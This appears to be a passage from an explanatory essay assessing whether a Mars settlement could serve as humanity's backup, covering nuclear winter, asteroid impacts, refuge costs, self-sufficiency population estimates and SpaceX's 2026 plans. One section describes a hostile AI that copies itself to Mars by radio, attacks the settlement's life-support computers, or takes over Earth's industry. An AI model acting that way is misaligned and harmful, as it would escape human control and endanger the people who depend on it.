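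Australia did much better than most countries in these simulations because it grows a lot of wheat and cooler weather did little harm to the crop. New Zealand also suffered less. Both are surrounded by ocean, which loses heat slowly, and both are far from the likely targets.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for the places where an organized society would be most likely to survive. In *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter and Other Abrupt Sunlight-Reducing Catastrophes* (2022), they ranked 38 island countries by factors that included food, energy and manufacturing. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest. New Zealand normally exports enough food to feed its population several times over, but it imports most of its liquid fuel and many of its machine parts. Boyd and Wilson warned that its society could still break down quickly if the country had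 not prepared.

Losing imported fuel and spare parts would be a disaster for New Zealand's economy, but people there could still drink from streams, burn wood, catch fish and grow potatoes. On Mars, the loss of one essential part could stop the oxygen supply.

### The two planets side by side

The Earth column below describes the worst years after the 150-million-ton war, mostly from Coupe's simulation and Xia's.

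| Condition | Earth after the war | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Breathable air | Yes, about 21% oxygen | No, 95% carbon dioxide |
| Air pressure | About 1,013 millibars at sea level | About 6 millibars |
| Average temperature | About 5°C | About −60°C |
| Sunlight at the ground | About 50 to 65 watts per square meter | Roughly 100 or more in clear weather |
| Water | Oceans, rivers and wells, but up to 58% less rain and snow | Ice that settlers must dig up and melt |
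| Food | About 90% fewer crop calories, plus fish, livestock and stores | Only what settlers grow or import |
| Radiation | Deadly in some places for days or weeks, much lower in most others | About 0.65 mSv a day in the open, permanently |
| Gravity | Normal | 38% of Earth's |

For the first few years after a nuclear war, a greenhouse on Mars could get more sunlight than an identical one in Iowa. Mars is further from the Sun, but its sky would be clearer than Earth's, which would be full of soot. However, the Martian greenhouse would also have to hold in its air and keep out far greater cold.

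Becker is right that Earth would still be more habitable than Mars after a nuclear war, because survivors on Earth would need far less technology than settlers on Mars. A well-stocked base on Mars could be a better place to live than a starving city on Earth, because the base would have food and machines that the city lacked. But the same supplies would keep more people alive on Earth, where nobody would have to use power to make air.

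The exceptions are local and temporary, such as areas of heavy fallout, where a person in the open could die of radiation sickness within weeks. Even there, a person would need a basement and some stored food and water, while a settler on Mars would need a sealed room, an oxygen supply and a heater for the rest of their life.

### Could any disaster make Mars the better planet?

Becker's main evidence for his claim that Earth would be more habitable than Mars after any disaster is that mammals survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. He told Duran that even six hours after the impact, with wildfires burning and a pulse of heat cooking animals on the surface, Earth was "more hospitable" to mammals than Mars has been at any point in its history.

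The argument works for sheltered animals, but an animal caught in the open by the heat might have died as quickly as it would on Mars. The mammals that lived were mostly small, and many probably sheltered in burrows or water. Their survival doesn't prove that people, who are bigger and need more food, would have survived the dark years that followed. Still, a burrow was enough to save some mammals on Earth, while an animal in a burrow on Mars would suffocate. Mars was warmer and wetter billions of years ago, but there is no sign that it ever had enough oxygen for a mammal.

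According to Coupe and colleagues, researchers have simulated the asteroid impact with tens of billions of tons of soot, at least a hundred times as much as in the largest war. The impact made the world too dark for photosynthesis, while the war would leave enough light for some plants to grow. If Earth remained more habitable than Mars after the asteroid, it would remain so after a nuclear winter. The asteroid left no radioactive fallout, so fallout needed a separate calculation.

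A much larger impact would make Earth less habitable than Mars. Earth's oceans contain about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms of water, and heating and evaporating it would take about 3.6 × 10^27 joules. An asteroid moving at 20 kilometers a second carries 2 × 10^8 joules per kilogram. If all that energy went into the water, a rocky asteroid about 225 kilometers wide could evaporate the oceans. In practice, much of the energy would heat rock or escape into space. Norman Sleep and colleagues estimated in 1989 that boiling the oceans would take an object about 440 kilometers wide.

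The result would be an atmosphere of steam, with a pressure about 270 times today's and temperatures of hundreds of degrees. No shelter on the surface could last until the steam rained out, perhaps thousands of years later. Mars would be cold and airless but much easier to live on. Becker's claim that no disaster could make Mars the better option is therefore false if taken literally.

Such an impact is extremely unlikely. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometers wide, and the largest known near-Earth asteroid, Ganymed, is about 35. A few objects in the asteroid belt are big enough to boil the oceans, but none is on a path toward Earth. Any impacts of that size probably happened more than 3.8 billion years ago. The smallest asteroid that could make Earth less habitable than Mars is between 10 and 440 kilometers wide, but nobody has worked out the exact size. Disasters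 that kill people without damaging the planet, such as a pandemic or hostile artificial intelligence, would leave Earth more habitable than Mars.

The Sun brightens by roughly 10% every billion years and will eventually make Earth less habitable than Mars, which an asteroid probably won't do. Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard estimated in 2021 that Earth's air will stay rich in oxygen for about another billion years, after which the warming Sun will leave plants too little carbon dioxide to keep producing oxygen. People on Earth would then need an oxygen supply, as they would on Mars, but would still have normal gravity and a thick atmosphere. Mars would become the better choice only later, once Earth was so hot that its oceans began to evaporate away. Mars would still have no breathable air, but settlers could heat a sealed room there more easily than they could cool one on Earth.

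## Whether a worse Mars makes the backup useless

A backup on Mars could work even though Earth would remain more habitable than Mars after almost any disaster. Suppose a virus killed everyone on Earth and harmed nothing else. If a settlement on Mars had escaped the virus, its people would be the only humans left, even though Earth would still have breathable air and crops in the fields.

Becker's argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that a backup must be a better place to live than the damaged original. The premise is reasonable for an evacuation, because survivors of a nuclear war who could travel anywhere should go to New Zealand rather than Mars. But Musk's settlers would already be on Mars when the disaster happened, and would only have to stay alive while everyone on Earth died.

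Becker makes a similar mistake about asteroids. He told Duran that the idea of Mars as a lifeboat is laughable, partly because Mars "gets more asteroid strikes than Earth does". That is probably true per square kilometer, since Mars is closer to the asteroid belt. But a backup that is riskier than the original is still useful if the two are unlikely to fail together. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits each planet about once in 100 million years, the chance of a hit in any given century is one in a million for Earth and one in a trillion for both planets.

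Musk also wants the settlement to help after disasters that leave survivors on Earth. In 2018 he said at the SXSW festival that another world war was likely at some point and could bring on a dark age, according to *Mars Colony Would Be a Hedge Against World War III*. Fox News' *Elon Musk* quotes him as wanting "enough of a seed of human civilization somewhere else to bring it back". Earth being the better planet helps this plan, because the settlers would have somewhere worth coming back to. But Australia and New Zealand could probably also help rebuild civilization after a nuclear war, and they are much closer than Mars.

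### Refuges on Earth

A better objection to Mars is that it costs too much. Sealed rooms, air purifiers and indoor farms would keep people alive on Earth as well as on Mars, and nobody would have to launch them. An American attack submarine costs more than $4 billion and can make oxygen and fresh water for about 130 people for as long as its food lasts. SpaceX has advertised space on early cargo flights to Mars at $100 million a metric ton, so $4 billion would buy space for about 40 tons, or two truckloads. Musk expects prices to fall steeply, but in 2019 he still estimated that a self-sufficient city would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion.

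Most refuges could also be much simpler than a Mars base. In 2015, Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra considered refuges underground, underwater and in space, and proposed a demanding standard called surface independence, under which the people inside could live without anything from Earth's surface. After a nuclear war, though, a bunker could filter the outside air and would mainly need food. Ten years of dry food for one person weighs a little over 2 metric tons, so a warehouse could hold enough to feed a thousand people through the worst nuclear winter that Coupe and colleagues simulated.

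Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, which defends Musk against an editorial in The Economist, grants that refuges on Earth would be cheap by comparison and that space may not be the best use of the money. Its argument for Mars is isolation, since the journey would act as a quarantine and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. A bunker on Earth is within reach of whatever is killing everyone else, and of hungry people who know where it is.

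Nick Beckstead, also writing in 2015, doubted that purpose-built refuges would make much difference. He argued that most catastrophes would either leave many survivors outside or kill the people inside too, and that submarines, government bunkers and isolated communities already offer some protection. If he is right, a Mars settlement would matter as a backup only in a catastrophe that killed everyone in all those places but spared the settlers. The critics' alternative of building another bunker would also add little safety.

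The philosopher Ian Stoner argued in 2017 that settling Mars would violate a duty to preserve it for science. Joseph Gottlieb replied in 2019 that protecting humanity from extinction could outweigh that duty, but he didn't claim to have shown that people are obliged to go. Émile Torres argued in 2018 that spreading through space could make catastrophe more likely, by creating societies that couldn't trust one another and had terrible weapons. Milan Ćirković answered in 2019 that a species confined to one planet will eventually die with it. He is right about the very long run, but it will be hundreds of millions of years before the Sun makes Earth unlivable, so his argument gives no reason to hurry.

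### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a catastrophe this century will kill everyone on Earth outside purpose-built refuges. The chance that a backup saves humanity is then 1 in 100 multiplied by the backup's chance of surviving the catastrophe. All the numbers here are invented, only to illustrate the calculation.

| Backup | Chance of outliving everyone else | Cases in 10,000 where it saves humanity |
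|---|---|---|
| Mars settlement that needs supplies from Earth | 1% | 1 |
| Refuge on Earth | 30% | 30 |
| Self-sufficient Mars settlement | 80% | 80 |

Mars is equally unpleasant in the first and last rows, but the settlements differ in whether they can survive without outside help. Habitability matters here because surviving without that help on a less habitable planet requires a larger economy, which costs more and takes longer to build.

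The delay in becoming self-sufficient could matter as much as the cost. Suppose the Mars settlement needs supplies for the first 90 years of the century and is self-sufficient for the last ten. If the catastrophe is equally likely in any year, the settlement saves humanity in about 9 cases instead of 80. A refuge that took ten years to build would save it in 27. Weinersmith and Weinersmith, quoted in *When Worlds Collide, or Not* (Fulton, 2025), write that anyone who wants a Mars that can outlive Earth had "better make sure Earth doesn't die for a very long time".

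A defender of Mars could reply that humanity can build both the refuge and the self-sufficient settlement. If they failed independently, at least one would survive in 86 of the 100 cases where everyone else died, compared with 30 for the refuge alone. Whether the 56 additional cases were worth trillions of dollars would depend on what else the money could do.

Practical Ethics claims that a second settled planet would at least halve the risk to humanity. That is true only if threats that could kill people on both planets make up no more than half of the risk. The same post puts the natural risk of extinction at no more than about 1 in a million a year, or 1 in 10,000 a century. The case for settling Mars soon therefore depends mostly on dangers that people create, which are also the most likely to spread to Mars with the settlers.

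### How many people self-sufficiency takes

Becker's objection about population doesn't depend on the unstated premise. If a million people can't keep a settlement running alone, Musk's city will die soon after Earth does, however habitable Mars is.

Becker gave Duran no source for his figure of half a billion to a billion people. He described it as the economic base for "a civilization like the one that we have now". He may have based it on the size of a large modern economy, since the United States and the European Union together have nearly 800 million people. In 2010, the science fiction writer Charles Stross similarly guessed that maintaining present technology on Mars would take at least 100 million people.

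Becker's figure may be too high. The Soviet Union had about 290 million people at its end and built its own rockets, reactors and computer chips, although it copied many of the chips and imported grain and machinery. But even a tenth of that population would be 29 times Musk's million. Musk himself told the writer Ross Andersen in 2014 that a million settlers would need "an incredible amount of productivity per person", because they would have to recreate the whole industrial base.

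Published estimates are far lower. Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer in Bordeaux, calculated in 2020 that 110 people could survive on Mars using local resources. He compared the hours of work that survival would take with the hours the settlers could supply, and the two balanced at 110 people. Larger groups do better because one person can do some jobs for everybody, such as running a furnace that makes glass. The result depends on guesses about how long each job would take. A settlement of 110 people also could not make microchips or most modern medicines.

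In 2023, Edgar Arguelles, Anamaria Berea and colleagues lowered the estimated minimum population to 22, but they simulated a mining base that received supplies from Earth. Cameron Smith's 2014 estimate of 14,000 to 44,000 was for the founders of a healthy population on a starship, and he considered inbreeding and accidents, not industry.

| Estimate | People | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Arguelles and colleagues | 22 | Workers to keep a base going with supplies from Earth |
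| Salotti | 110 | Enough working hours to survive on local resources |
| Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | Founders of a genetically healthy population |
| Musk | 1 million | A city that survives when the rockets stop |
| Stross | At least 100 million | An economy that can maintain present technology |
| Becker | 500 million to 1 billion | The economic base of a civilization like today's |

A backup would need a population somewhere between Salotti's number and Becker's. Settlers could live without most of what a modern economy makes, but they would need air, heat, food and medicine, and the machines that make them. Even keeping the air breathable is harder than it sounds. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a set of giant greenhouses in Arizona. Over 16 months the oxygen fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in.

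Robots could reduce the number of people a settlement needs. Musk has suggested that by 2036 AI and robots may produce more than people can consume, according to Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026). AI could also supply specialist knowledge that a small settlement would lack. But the settlers would then have to make robots and chips, or store enough spares.

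Storing spares might be enough, because the settlement may not have to last forever. If a virus killed everyone on Earth and then died out, settlers with ten years of spare parts and a working ship could go home. They could return because Earth would still be the better planet, as Becker himself claims, so a useful backup could be much smaller than half a billion people. The settlers would still have to make fuel and land without help, and people who had grown up in Martian gravity might struggle on Earth.

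### Threats that follow people

In an interview with Tablet magazine that Kommersant reported in December 2026, Musk named natural catastrophe, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats to humanity. An asteroid kills people by damaging the planet, but a virus or a hostile AI could kill them without damaging it. Mars's value as a backup against those two threats depends on whether they can reach it.

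Musk wrote in reply to a critic on X on July 25, 2026, "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars." Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), an article by a seller of Tesla accessories, explains Musk's view that the difficulty of the journey would hold such dangers back. It gives a pandemic and a rogue AI as examples, but neither appears in its quotes from Musk.

The argument works well for pandemics. A six-month trip is longer than the incubation period of nearly all infectious diseases, so an infected crew would usually fall ill on the way. Ships can leave only about every 26 months, so none would arrive for much of that time. But quarantine also works on Earth. American Samoa closed its ports during the 1918 influenza pandemic and had no deaths from the disease, while neighboring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. A quarantine of Mars would be harder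 to break, because getting there requires a spacecraft rather than a small boat.

The argument is much weaker for AI, because software can travel to Mars by radio in 3 to 22 minutes. A hostile AI could transmit a copy of itself or attack the settlement's computers, which would control the air supply. The settlers could cut the link if they realized in time, but an AI that had taken over Earth's industry could also build rockets. Practical Ethics accepts that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to leave one world alone, though it argues that distance would give people time to respond.

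Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised this problem with Musk more than a decade ago. In Hassabis's retelling, reported in Windows Central's *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work*, Musk described Mars as a backup planet in case something went wrong, and Hassabis asked, "What if AI was the thing that went wrong?" Business Insider, citing The New York Times, reports that Musk was speechless and had not considered the risk, but Musk said in 2026 that he had always known about it. Maureen Dowd's 2017 account in Vanity Fair supports Musk, because in it he suggested Mars as a refuge from AI, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow.

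The accounts also give different dates for the meeting. Hassabis places it in 2014, while Fox News' *Elon Musk boasts accomplishments, slams critics at New York Times event* places it in 2012 and says Musk later invested in DeepMind. The earlier date fits better, since Google bought the company in January 2014.

The investor Peter Thiel has claimed that Musk took the point so seriously that in 2024 he stopped believing in Mars. The futurist Amy Webb repeated the claim on a podcast in July 2025, in a passage posted under the title *Elon stopped believing in Mars*. Musk's posts in 2026 suggest otherwise.

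War falls somewhere in between. A commenter on the Practical Ethics post argued that anyone able to kill everybody in bunkers and submarines could easily send a few warheads to Mars. The settlement would be easier to find than a submarine, and a hole in its wall could be fatal. But countries fighting each other on Earth might have no reason to attack it, and missiles would take months to arrive.

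### Replies from supporters of space settlement

Jeff Foust, who reviewed Becker's book in The Space Review, accepts the list of hazards on Mars but objects that Becker confuses what people can't do now with what they can never do. He compares it to trying to build an F-35 fighter jet in 1925.

Foust supports this charge with a poor example, a sentence in which Becker writes that a large Martian city "probably isn't possible". Other remarks fit it better. Becker writes elsewhere in the book, "We aren't leaving the Earth," and he told Duran that putting a billion people on Mars "is never going to happen". He gives good reasons to think that no settlement will be self-sufficient for a long time, but they don't rule out a self-sufficient one in 500 years, when launches may be cheap and robots may do most of the work.

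Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, has argued since the 1990s for settling Mars mainly as a new frontier. He expects a labor shortage to make the settlers inventive, and proposes that they pay for imports by licensing their inventions on Earth. Becker's case against Mars as a backup doesn't affect this argument, because Zubrin's settlement doesn't have to outlive Earth and would need Earth as a customer.

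### SpaceX's plans in 2026

SpaceX still describes its purpose as providing a backup. Its prospectus, quoted in Pakaluk's *Read the Prospectus*, calls reliance on one planet "a single point of failure" and promises "species-level redundancy". But the same passage says extinction-level events happen "over periods measurable in millions of years", which gives no reason to go this century. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had tied part of Musk's pay to a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people.

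Musk's timetable for Mars has slipped. He had planned to send five uncrewed ships in 2026 and people in 2028. On February 8, 2026, he announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026). He thought the Moon city might take less than ten years and a Mars city more than 20. He expected work on Mars to start in five to seven years. DW gives 2030 as the target for the first uncrewed voyages. According to Basenor, the launch window in late 2026 will pass without a mission.

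In July, Musk said he hoped to take as many as tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years. He called the number rather outrageous, given that only about a dozen people have ever been to the Moon (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). Jim Cantrell, a rocket executive who worked with Musk in 2001, told Fortune in August that the plan for lunar factories was "pure insanity" and that Musk would do it anyway.

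Musk chose the Moon for speed. Ships can leave every ten days and arrive in two, so SpaceX can learn from its mistakes much faster than it could with Mars. The Moon is even less habitable than Mars, with practically no air and less than half of Mars's gravity, so Musk is plainly not choosing his backup for its habitability. The Moon would also be a weaker quarantine, since a traveler could catch measles on Earth and arrive a week before the first symptoms.

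In December 2026 Musk proposed a much simpler backup, using lasers to engrave human knowledge on stone or another durable material and storing copies on the Moon and Mars. Tribuna reports that the idea has no budget, launch date or mission. The engravings would need no air, food or spare parts, but survivors on Earth would need a space program to read them.
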